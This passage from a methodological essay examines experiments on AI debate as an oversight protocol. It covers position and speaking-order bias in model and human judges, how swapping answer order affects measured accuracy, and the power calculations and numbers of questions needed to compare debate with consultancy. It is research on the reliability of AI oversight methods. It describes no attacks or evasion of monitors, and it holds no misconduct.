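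| Debate | 0.5 | 0.8 | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Debate's lead | | | +10 | −20 | −5 |

An experiment that always put the correct answer first would show debate winning by 10 points, when it really loses by 5. With a second judge that has the opposite preference in debates (*q* = 0.2), the same experiment would show debate losing by 20 points. The two results would look like a large reversal between judges, although debate loses by 5 points with both when the order is balanced.

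Balancing the order does not undo all the harm, because a biased judge may also overrule what it partly knows. *DIAL* (2026), which develops a way to correct for order effects in model judges, notes that the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, a standard model for paired comparisons, can include such an effect:

log-odds of choosing the first answer = strength of first answer − strength of second answer + *b*,

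where *b* is the pull of the first position. Suppose the correct answer is stronger by 1. Without position bias, the judge is right 73% of the time. With *b* = 1, it is right 88% of the time when the correct answer is first and 50% when it is second, an average of 69%. The missing 4 points are a real loss that a developer using this judge would also suffer, so a fair comparison of protocols should include them.

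### Which of Khan and colleagues' results are safe?

Khan and colleagues ran their experiments between November 2023 and January 2024, on models that newer ones have long since surpassed. Like Michael and colleagues, they used QuALITY questions about stories hidden from the judge. For model judges, they had one set of 400 questions and another of 291, which they used for tournaments between debaters. They set aside 200 questions for human judges, including 47 for the final test.

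Human judges reached 88% accuracy after debates and 78% after assigned consultancies, compared with 60% unaided. On the same 47 questions, model judges reached 76% after debates, 54% after consultancies and 48% unaided. A model that could read the story reached 92.5%.

Forty-seven questions is a small set, but these gaps are large. If each question counts only once, debate's 22-point lead over consultancy with model judges has an unpaired interval of about 3 to 41 points. Debate was also ahead with every model judge on the 400 questions. The human baseline of 60% came from a separate experiment with 480 verdicts on 24 questions. Even if those counted as only 24 independent verdicts, and the debate verdicts as only 47, debate's 28-point lead over this baseline would have an interval of 6 to 50 points.

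When human judges compared debate with consultancy, the researchers report p = 0.001 if the judge only read a transcript and p = 0.048 if the judge could also ask questions. The 21 judges gave 953 verdicts, split roughly equally among the protocols for every judge and every question, so differences in judges' skill and question difficulty largely cancel. Michael and colleagues' experiment did not guarantee this.

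Khan and colleagues found that swapping the two answers could greatly change a model judge's accuracy. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest position bias under every protocol. GPT-4-Turbo was about as biased as people, except that people were more biased when they answered unaided, which is when they would have to guess most often. GPT-4-Base, which had not been fine-tuned, always chose option A when the researchers tried it as a scorer. A judge that always chooses A would score 100% if the correct answer always came first, and 50% if it came first half the time.

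The researchers expected GPT-4-Turbo to be close to 50% confident on questions where the swap changed its verdict. Its confidence was lower on those questions, but in about a quarter of cases it stayed above 98%. A judge's stated confidence therefore doesn't reliably identify verdicts that depend on position.

Kenton and colleagues, citing private communication, report that when Khan's team used a single order, they always put the correct answer first. This design inflates accuracy, but it does not affect the headline results. Khan and colleagues showed model judges each debate twice, once with the debaters' order swapped, and randomised the order of the answers for human judges. They also measured model judges' position bias on the 47 questions, for the other protocols as well as debate.

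The team's earlier trials are harder to interpret. In them, GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten benchmarks without a hidden text, and debate did worse than a single model on nine. A preference for the first answer cannot explain these losses, because if the correct answer always came first and the judge favoured that position, debate's true accuracy would be even lower. But the single-model score was the best of four prompting methods on each benchmark, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, which might explain part of the losses. These trials are therefore weaker support than they first appear for the loss that Gemini 1.5 Pro showed on closed tasks when it judged its own debates.

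### Randomise the order or judge twice?

Khan and colleagues recommend judging every debate in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments. Kenton and colleagues tested whether this is necessary by comparing two procedures. In one, each question appeared once, with the answers in random order. In the other, it appeared in both orders, with a new debate for each. Mean accuracy did not differ significantly, and using both orders reduced the variance slightly.

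The researchers also recorded how often judges chose each position. Many judges clearly preferred one position, often more strongly in debates than under the other protocols. Since accuracy barely changed, they concluded that randomising the order is enough.

The recommendation is sound, but the comparison could not have shown that position bias is harmless. A random order already removes the inflation on average, so both procedures estimate the same balanced accuracy, however biased the judge is. The recorded positions say more. Let *a*₁ be the judge's accuracy when the correct answer is first and *a*₂ its accuracy when it is second. In a balanced set,

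share of first choices − ½ = (*a*₁ − *a*₂)/2.

This is also the amount by which *a*₁ exceeds the balanced accuracy. A judge that picks the first answer 60% of the time in a balanced set would gain exactly 10 points if the correct answer always came first. The result does not depend on the guessing model, so readers of any study that publishes the share of first choices can calculate how much a fixed order would have distorted its accuracies.

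Randomising the order leaves some noise. With 128 questions, the share with the correct answer first typically differs from 50% by 4.4 points. For the judge with *d* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.7, this changes accuracy by only about 0.9 points. Assigning exactly half the questions to each order removes this noise.

Judging each question twice makes the estimate more precise, but so would spending the effort on more questions. For the same judge, the standard errors are:

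| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 128 questions, one verdict each in random order | 3.8 points |
| 128 questions, two verdicts in the same order | 3.2 points |
| 128 questions, one verdict in each order | 3.0 points |
| 256 questions, one verdict each in random order | 2.7 points |

Extra verdicts add more precision here when they judge new questions than when they repeat old ones with the positions swapped. Swapping is better only if the judge, when guessing, picks its favoured position more than about 85% of the time. But a new question also requires a new debate, whereas Khan's method reuses the old transcript, so swapping may still take less work for the same gain in precision.

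The two teams' methods of swapping also measure different things. When a judge reads the same speeches in both orders, a consistent shift towards one position must come from the order. When the debaters argue again for the second order, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a changed verdict may come from better or worse arguments. But the new debates also average out some of the randomness in the transcripts.

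### What a non-significant difference leaves open

Kenton and colleagues also compared simultaneous and sequential debate. In simultaneous debate, both debaters write each round without seeing what the other is writing. In sequential debate, Alice goes first and Bob can answer her in the same round, so she cannot rebut his last speech. The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy and took this to mean that the asymmetry is unimportant.

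When a difference is not significant, its confidence interval includes zero, but it may also include differences large enough to matter. If the comparison on the closed tasks used all 640 questions, and the two styles led to different verdicts, one right and one wrong, on 21% of them, the interval would extend about 3.6 points either way. A true difference of 3 points would then be significant in only about 38% of such experiments. Under the same assumptions, debate's lead over the unaided judge with GPT-3.5, which had a p-value of 0.037, would be about 3.8 points. An effect of turn style nearly that large could easily go undetected.

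With the 3-point margin from the earlier example, 640 questions would be too few to show that turn style makes no practical difference, even if the two accuracies came out exactly equal.

Average accuracy also doesn't show whether the last speaker has an advantage in a balanced experiment, where the defender of the correct answer speaks last in half the debates. If judges are right in 80% of debates when the correct side speaks last and 60% when it speaks first, their average accuracy is 70%. Judges unaffected by speaking order could have the same average. The direct test is to compare how often the second speaker wins in sequential and simultaneous debates.

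### Position bias in newer model judges

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how often model judges contradicted themselves when the researchers reversed the order of two answers. Across 1,120 pairs of answers, the rate was 76.2% for Llama-3-8B, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Not all of this is position bias, because a judge that guesses will also contradict itself by chance. In the guessing model, a judge contradicts itself when it picks the first position both times or the second position both times, so

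share of contradictions = (1 − *d*)(*q*² + (1 − *q*)²).

A judge with no preference for either position (*q* = ½) contradicts itself on half the pairs where it guesses. Unbiased guessing on about half of all pairs could therefore explain Gemini's 25.3%. Llama's 76.2% is too high for unbiased guessing alone, which produces at most 50%. To reach 76.2% by guessing, a judge that must choose one of the two answers would have to pick its favoured position in at least 86% of its guesses.

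Counting how often a judge chose each position separates bias from noise more directly. *BayesJudge* (2026) does this for three judges on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, using only cases where the judge's preference changed with the order.

| Judge | Cases where order mattered | First position both times | Second position both times | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
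| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

Unbiased noise would divide the cases about equally between the two positions. All three judges favoured the second position, and Claude Haiku chose it almost every time. DeepSeek's bias is close to zero in the researchers' model, but even its split of 68 to 38 would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.005 if the cases are independent).

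Khan and colleagues, by contrast, report that their older judges tended to choose A over B. An experiment that always put the correct answer first would have overstated those judges' accuracy and understated that of the newer ones. Researchers therefore cannot correct for position bias by assuming its direction, and a bias measured on summaries may not carry over to debates.

### Answer order and speaking order

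In direct question answering, only the order of the options can matter. A debate adds the order of the speeches and, with sequential turns, who replies to whom. Khan's team and Kenton's team always put the defender of the first option first in the transcript, so swapping the answers also swapped the order of the speeches. This may be one reason Kenton's team found more position bias in debates than under the other protocols, since the option order and the speech order both pointed to the same answer.

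Separating the effects of answer order and speaking order takes four versions of each debate, with the correct answer listed first or second and its defender placed first or second in the transcript. Comparing the two answer orders, averaged over the speaking orders, gives the effect of answer order, and the effect of speaking order is calculated the same way. All four versions can use the same speeches if the turns are simultaneous. If the turns are sequential, the debaters have to argue again when the speaking order changes, because the second speaker has replied to the first.

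Carro and colleagues used simultaneous turns and swapped the arguments, partly because their earlier work had suggested that sequential debate can favour the second speaker. Some debaters may also do better in one format than the other. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) rated debaters by how often they won, using the Elo system from chess. GPT-4o did considerably better in simultaneous debates and Gemini 2.0 Flash in sequential ones, while o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed little. The ranking of the models stayed mostly the same.

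*When Order Matters* (2026) found the opposite, an advantage for the first speaker, in discussions among three models. The strongest model influenced the group's answer more when it spoke first than when it spoke last, and the group was also more accurate. But the group decided by majority vote, so the models that heard the first speaker also voted. A judge who takes no part in the debate may react differently.

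There is less evidence about human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. The speaking order was the same in every debate about a given story, so the effect of order on the verdicts cannot be separated from the effect of the story.

The side accusing the real culprit always spoke first in two of the four stories and always second in the other two, so a difference in difficulty between the two pairs could look like an effect of speaking order. There are six ways to choose which two stories have the correct side first. Even the most extreme result, in which both stories in one pair have higher accuracy than both in the other, would occur by chance in two of those six, counting both directions. A test that treats the story as the unit therefore cannot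 give a p-value below 0.33, no matter how many people take part. Running every story in both speaking orders would separate the two effects without adding participants.

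## How many questions a reliable ranking needs

Before running an experiment, researchers can calculate how many questions it needs. The calculation depends on power, the probability that a study will find a statistically significant difference when the true difference has a given size. Most researchers aim for 80% power. A study's minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference it would detect with that probability.

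For years, few people who tested language models did this calculation. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined 57 claims of improvement on GLUE, a then-popular set of language tests, and estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had 80% power. On MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, the 1,725 test items were enough to reliably detect a gain of 1.6 percentage points, but the average claimed gain was 0.6. The models are now obsolete, but the same calculation applies to comparisons of oversight protocols.

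### From power to a number of questions

Let δ (delta) be debate's true lead over another protocol, and ψ (psi) the discordant share, the share of questions that exactly one of the two protocols gets right. As in the paired standard error, the difference between the two scores on a question has a variance of ψ − δ². If debate has no true lead, the variance is simply ψ. The number of questions, *n*, then follows in three steps:

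1. The test starts from the assumption of no true lead, so it counts an observed lead as significant when it exceeds z(α/2)√(ψ/*n*). Here α is the accepted rate of false positives, and z(α/2) is the number of standard errors that a result must reach. At the 5% level it is 1.96.
2. The observed lead varies around δ with a standard error of √((ψ − δ²)/*n*). Let β be the accepted chance of missing a real lead. To keep the chance of a miss down to β, δ must lie z(β) standard errors above the threshold. For 80% power, β is 20% and z(β) is 0.84.
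3. Therefore δ = z(α/2)√(ψ/*n*) + z(β)√((ψ − δ²)/*n*). Multiplying by √*n*, dividing by δ and squaring gives

*n* = [z(α/2)√ψ + z(β)√(ψ − δ²)]² / δ².

Zarathu's online calculator, *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Compare Paired Proportions*, uses this formula and cites a 1987 article by R. J. Connor as its source. In *Power and sample size evaluation for the mcnemar test*, Lachin (1992) checked several such formulas against exact calculations and found this one fairly accurate, though it usually gave slightly more questions than needed.

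When the lead δ is small, the number of questions needed, *n*, is close to 7.85ψ/δ², where ψ is the discordant share. Halving the lead therefore quadruples *n*, and halving the discordant share halves it.

In a February 2026 experiment, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate changed 21% of the verdicts that a judge gave without reading any speeches. If we take this as a realistic value of ψ, detecting a 10-point lead requires (1.96 × 0.458 + 0.84 × 0.447)² / 0.01, or about 160 questions. A 5-point lead requires about 660, and a 2-point lead about 4,100. With 128 questions, the minimum detectable effect is about 11 points.

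The table shows how much these figures depend on the discordant share.

| Discordant share | 10-point lead | 5-point lead | 3-point lead | 2-point lead | Detectable with 128 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | Impossible | Impossible | 400 | 900 | None |
| 10% | 77 | 310 | 870 | 1,960 | 7.8 points |
| 21% | 160 | 660 | 1,830 | 4,120 | 11.2 points |
| 42% | 330 | 1,320 | 3,660 | 8,240 | 15.9 points |

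The 4.6% in the first row is the share of verdicts that consultancy changed in the same experiment. Some leads are impossible in that row because one protocol cannot lead by more than the share of questions on which the two differ. With 128 questions, the protocols would differ on only about six. An exact test cannot reach significance with fewer than six, and with exactly six, all must favour the same protocol. The 42% row applies when both protocols are 70% accurate and their errors are unrelated.

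### Estimating the discordant share

The 21% and 4.6% figures each compare a protocol with the judge who saw no speeches, so they only limit the range of how often debate and consultancy could differ from each other. If debate changes 21% of the verdicts and consultancy 4.6%, the two must disagree on between 16.4% and 25.6% of questions. Detecting a 5-point lead of one over the other would then take about 510 to 800 questions.

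The discordant share, ψ, can also be estimated from published confidence intervals. Rearranging the formula for the paired standard error gives ψ = *n* × SE² + δ². For the five pairs of models that Elasky and colleagues tested in May, the intervals for debate's lead in accuracy over consultancy imply discordant shares of about 8%, 13%, 13%, 15% and 20%. At those shares, detecting a 5-point lead would take between 250 and 630 questions. All five shares are below 21%, so 21% is a slightly cautious choice.

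For a new combination of task and judge, researchers can estimate the discordant share with a small pilot. If the share is 21% in 100 pilot questions, the true share is probably between 13% and 29%, and detecting a 5-point lead takes between 410 and 910 questions. The pilot is too small to estimate the lead itself reliably. Card and colleagues also advise against calculating a finished study's power from the difference it observed, because the result adds no information beyond the p-value.

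The formula does not apply to measures such as macro-F1, which are not simple averages over questions. For these, Card and colleagues recommend simulation. The researcher assumes how often each protocol accepts correct and incorrect solutions, generates thousands of artificial data sets, runs the planned test on each, and counts how often it finds a significant difference in the right direction. Multiplying a measure's standard error by 2.8, if it is known, also gives the approximate minimum detectable effect.

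The power function in evalci, Chandrahas's software library, can calculate how many questions are needed, but by default it treats the two sets of verdicts as independent. Under that assumption, distinguishing 70% from 75% accuracy requires about 1,250 questions, nearly twice the 660 that a paired comparison needs when ψ is 21%. A simulation option lets users link the two sets through shared question difficulty, but Chandrahas describes the setting for this link as only indicative.

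The choice of test also affects power. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) found that two common versions of the test, the exact one and one with a "continuity correction", have considerably less power than the plain version. These are the two versions in evalci. The continuity correction raises the number of questions needed by roughly 2/δ, or about 40 for a 5-point lead. The mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, performs almost as well as the plain one.

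### Many comparisons or one chosen in advance

A stricter significance threshold requires more questions. With a Bonferroni correction for nine comparisons, z(α/2) rises from 1.96 to 2.77, and a 5-point lead needs about 1,090 questions. With a correction for the 39 comparisons in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, z(α/2) rises to 3.22, and the same lead needs about 1,400. Holm's rule may require somewhat fewer, depending on the results of the other comparisons.

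Choosing a single main comparison before seeing the data brings the requirement back to 660. That comparison can still use several tasks and protocols. Statisticians call a weighted sum of results, with weights that add up to zero, a contrast. A researcher who expects debate to help more when the judge cannot see a text could fix this one in advance:

contrast = average lead on the three extractive tasks − average lead on the five closed tasks.

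For each judge, one test replaces eight separate ones. With 128 questions per task and a discordant share of 21%, its standard error is 3.0 points and its minimum detectable effect is 8.3 points. The researcher should also fix the number of questions in advance. Card and colleagues warn that anyone who keeps adding data until a result is significant will eventually succeed, even when there is no real difference.

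### Reversals need power twice

A contrast can show that debate's lead changed, but not that it changed sign. The sign test requires leads in opposite directions, each more than 1.64 standard errors from zero, so the study needs enough questions in both conditions. If the conditions use separate questions, the chance of passing is the product of the chances in each condition, so an 80% chance overall requires about an 89% chance in each.

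With ψ = 0.21, the requirements are as follows.

| True leads in the two conditions | Questions in each condition | Total |
|---|---|---|
| +10 and −10 points | 172 | 345 |
| +5 and −5 points | 700 | 1,400 |
| +2 and −2 points | 4,400 | 8,800 |

With 128 questions in each condition, a real change from +5 to −5 points would pass the sign test about 12% of the time. Pooling tasks raises that chance. One judge in Kenton and colleagues' study saw 384 extractive and 640 closed questions, which gives about a 60% chance of detecting a reversal of that size between the two task types.

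When the two leads differ in size, the smaller one largely determines how many questions are needed. If debate leads by 15 points in one condition and trails by 6 in the other, the first condition needs about 140 questions and the second about 370. Dividing the questions equally would waste many of them on the first condition, where the ranking is already clear.

Detecting that a lead has shrunk without changing sign can take even more questions. If debate's advantage falls from 5 points to 2.5, detecting that 2.5-point change takes about 5,200 questions in each condition. Most studies in this field use too few questions to distinguish a lead that halved from one that stayed the same.

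### Ranking several protocols

To establish a full ranking, a study must find a significant gap between every pair of neighbouring protocols. Because every gap must be significant, the study doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons, but it does need more power, since one non-significant gap leaves the ranking incomplete. Suppose neighbours are always 5 points apart, each pair has a discordant share of 21%, and every question goes through every protocol. For an 80% chance that every gap is significant, a study needs about 880 questions for three protocols, 1,000 for four and 1,090 for five.

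The number of protocols matters less than how close their scores are. Five protocols spread evenly over 10 points are only 2.5 points apart, and ranking them takes about 4,400 questions. Small gaps are also why MMLU's 14,042 questions were not enough to separate all nine models in Chandrahas's reanalysis. The three unresolved gaps were between 0.8 and 1.3 points, and Chandrahas could not use a paired test without the answers to individual questions.

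A developer often doesn't need the full ranking. If debate is 8 points ahead of two other protocols that are 1 point apart, about 300 questions are enough to show that debate beats both. Finding out which of the other two is better would take more than 16,000.

### Why small studies exaggerate

In a small study, only a large observed lead can be significant. With 128 questions and a discordant share of 21%, the lead has to reach about 8 points. If the true lead is 2 points, every significant result in the right direction overstates it by a factor of at least four. Sometimes chance makes the worse protocol appear significantly better.

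The table shows what happens on average when ψ is 21%.

| Questions | True lead | Power | Average size of a significant lead | Share of significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2 points | 8% | 9.7 points | 9% |
| 128 | 5 points | 23% | 10.3 points | 0.3% |
| 128 | 10 points | 70% | 12.0 points | Almost none |
| 640 | 2 points | 20% | 4.6 points | 0.5% |
| 640 | 5 points | 79% | 5.7 points | Almost none |

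With 128 questions, the average significant result is nearly the same whether the true lead is 2 points or 5, so a reader who sees only significant results learns little about how much debate helps. Card and colleagues give a similar example with 500 questions, a true gap of 2 points and a discordant share of 10%. Power is about 25%, and significant results overstate the gap by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 questions, power is almost 80% and the factor falls to 1.1.

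Results with the wrong sign matter most for claims of reversal. Suppose debate truly leads by 2 points on every task, and many teams test it on 128 questions each. About one in eleven of the significant results will show debate losing. If journals and blogs report mainly significant results, readers will see large gains in some studies and large losses in others, and may wrongly conclude that debate's value depends on the task.

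Some caution also applies to the largest estimates from Elasky and colleagues. Debate's 15.7-point lead in macro-F1 with the two Opus models comes from 120 puzzles and has a standard error of about 5 points. A lead on this measure had to reach about 10 points to be significant, and the minimum detectable effect is about 14, so a repeat with more puzzles might well find a smaller lead. Exaggeration is less of a concern for the 14-point lead with the stronger Qwen pair, which comes from 976 problems.

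### Spending a fixed budget

A team that can run a fixed number of debates can use them for new questions, repeated debates about the same questions, more judges or more tasks. In Miller's example with 198 questions and typical noise, producing ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Using those 1,980 runs on 1,980 different questions would lower it to 4.2 points. Even unlimited repeats on the original 198 questions could not bring it below 6.6 points.

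New questions are not free, though, since someone has to write them and check the answers. Let *W* be the variance of debate's true advantage from question to question, and *S* the combined rerun variance of the two protocols. If each question costs *c*₁ to prepare and each run of both protocols costs *c*₂, then *n* questions with *k* runs each cost *n*(*c*₁ + *kc*₂), and the variance of the lead is (*W* + *S*/*k*)/*n*. Multiplying the two removes *n* and leaves

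*Wc*₁ + *Sc*₂ + *Wc*₂*k* + *Sc*₁/*k*.

This is smallest when

*k* = √(*Sc*₁ / *Wc*₂).

In Miller's example, *S* is three times *W*. If preparing a question costs as much as running both protocols on it, the best *k* is 1.7, so one or two runs per question are enough. If preparing it costs twelve times as much, as it might for an expert-written science problem, six runs are best. When a large benchmark supplies free questions, every run should use a new one.

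Adding judges and tasks instead helps show whether a result holds beyond the original setting. Each design in the next table uses 1,280 runs per protocol. The calculation assumes that *W* = 0.07 and *S* = 0.14, and that debate's true lead has a standard deviation of 3 points across judges and 4 points across tasks. These values are invented but plausible.

| Design | Standard error for the tested judges and tasks | Standard error for similar judges and tasks |
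|---|---|---|
| 1 task, 1 judge, 128 questions, 10 runs each | 2.6 points | 5.6 points |
| 1 task, 1 judge, 1,280 questions | 1.3 points | 5.2 points |
| 1 task, 5 judges, 256 questions, 1 run per judge | 2.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 10 tasks, 1 judge, 128 questions per task | 1.3 points | 3.5 points |
| 10 tasks, 5 judges, 128 questions per task, 1 judge per question | 1.3 points | 2.2 points |

Spreading the runs over ten tasks and five judges is the best design for estimating debate's average lead, and it doesn't reduce precision for the judges and tasks tested. But it is poor for detecting a reversal between two particular tasks, because each task has only 128 questions. Putting most of the questions into those two tasks would be a better test.

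Adding a judge sometimes takes much less work than adding a debate. When Elasky and colleagues changed the judge and the prompt, they reran only the final verdicts on transcripts they already had. When transcripts can be reused like this, a team can have every judge read every transcript, which also makes comparisons between judges more precise.

### Showing that two protocols are equally good

An equivalence test checks whether the difference between two protocols lies within a margin chosen in advance, such as 3 points. It starts by assuming that the true difference is at least 3 points in one direction or the other, whereas an ordinary test starts by assuming no difference. Two one-sided tests must then reject both a lead of 3 points or more and a deficit of 3 points or more. If each test uses the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely inside the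 margin. The earlier calculations used the 95% interval, which is slightly stricter.

If the protocols really are equal, an equivalence test with 80% power needs about

*n* = 8.56ψ / margin².

With ψ = 0.21, this is about 720 questions for a 5-point margin and 2,000 for a 3-point margin. If one protocol is truly 1 point better, the 3-point margin requires about 3,200 questions, because the true difference is closer to one edge of the margin.

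Elasky and colleagues' intervals allow a rough version of this test for the two pairs of models without a clear gain. For gpt-oss, the 90% interval for debate's lead in macro-F1 runs from about −0.5 to +3.3, which is within a 5-point margin but not a 3-point one. For the weaker Qwen pair, it runs from about −2.9 to +2.5, which is within both margins, though only narrowly within the 3-point one. These checks are only illustrative, because nobody fixed a margin before seeing the results. They do show why a study should report the interval as well as the minimum detectable effect, which describes what the design could find but not what the data have ruled out.

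Equivalence is easier to establish when two protocols usually produce the same verdict. Elasky and colleagues compared full debate with a shorter version in which the judge sees only the critic's opening statement. For the three pairs of models that gained from debate, the judge's verdicts under the two versions differed on 1% to 6% of questions, so accuracy on the questions tested could differ by at most 6 points. At that rate of disagreement, the minimum detectable effect on the coding problems is about 1 to 2 points, which strongly supports dropping the later speeches if the aim is only an accurate verdict. On the 120 puzzles it is about 3 to 6 points, so the comparison could have missed a modest loss there.

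### Hard benchmarks and human judges

Some datasets have too few questions to reach these numbers. The ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set has only 120 puzzles, so with a discordant share of 15% the minimum detectable effect is about 10 points. Other sets are small because they were filtered, such as the sets of 72 to 153 questions used to compare debate with disagreement resolution. Easier questions are more plentiful, but a judge who can answer them alone has little need for oversight.

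Repeating debates helps up to a point, and combining several hard sets can estimate the average lead with useful precision. But neither method can reliably detect a 5-point reversal between two sets of about 100 questions each. Miller suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000 questions. His calculation gives 969 questions for detecting a 3-point difference, fewer than the 1,830 in the table above, because it assumes no noise from rerunning the models.

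The number of human judges limits studies even more. Each person can judge a given question under only one protocol, so a study loses part of the benefit of pairing. Suppose each person judges one session, and the true accuracies are 60% after debate and 50% after consultancy. An unpaired test with 80% power needs about 390 people per protocol, but Carro and colleagues' main comparison had 92 and 80. At the hourly rates they paid, and assuming half an hour per session, the judges would cost about £5,500 in total. Detecting a 5-point difference with the same power would require about 1,560 people per protocol and cost about £22,000.

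A study needs fewer people if each one judges several sessions. If each person judges four, and verdicts by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, each protocol needs about 500 sessions instead of 390, but only about 125 people. Card and colleagues found similar problems in human ratings of machine-written text. They estimated that the most common design in 2019, with three raters and 100 items, typically had less than 80% power unless the difference was at least about a fifth of the rating scale.

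A team with little money for human judges can test many protocols with model judges first, then run one well-powered comparison with human judges. This works only if results from model judges are a reasonable guide to which comparisons matter with human judges.

### When a few questions are enough

Some researchers object that calculations like these overstate how many questions are needed, because the effects worth finding are large. Detecting a 20-point lead takes only about 56 questions when the discordant share is 30%. Elasky and Nakasako found that when both proposed programs were wrong, the judge was right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after a consultancy. To detect a difference that large, 15 to 20 such cases would usually be enough.

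The objection is right about single large effects, which don't need 1,000 questions each. But even this example needs more questions than it seems to. Both programs were correct in 82% of the debates, so both were wrong in at most 18%, and finding 15 to 20 debates where both were wrong takes at least 80 to 110 questions. The effect on the judge's overall accuracy was also much smaller. Debate changed 21% of verdicts compared with showing no speeches, and 76% of those changes were for the worse. If the rest were for the better, the net loss is 0.21 × (0.76 − 0.24), or about 11 points, which takes about 140 questions to detect.

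A reversal is reliable only if the difference between the protocols is clear in both conditions. Sets of only 126 and 88 questions were enough to show a reversal between disagreement resolution and double consultancy because both observed differences were well over 10 points. In most candidate reversals, one protocol leads clearly in one condition but trails by only a few points in the other, and testing more questions is the only way to tell whether that deficit is real.

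Researchers also rarely know an effect's size beforehand, and an earlier small study is likely to have exaggerated it, so it is safer to plan for the smallest difference that would change a decision. If a developer would switch protocols for a 5-point gain, which is 500 fewer errors in 10,000 judgments, the study needs about 660 questions, even if the developer expects a 20-point gain.
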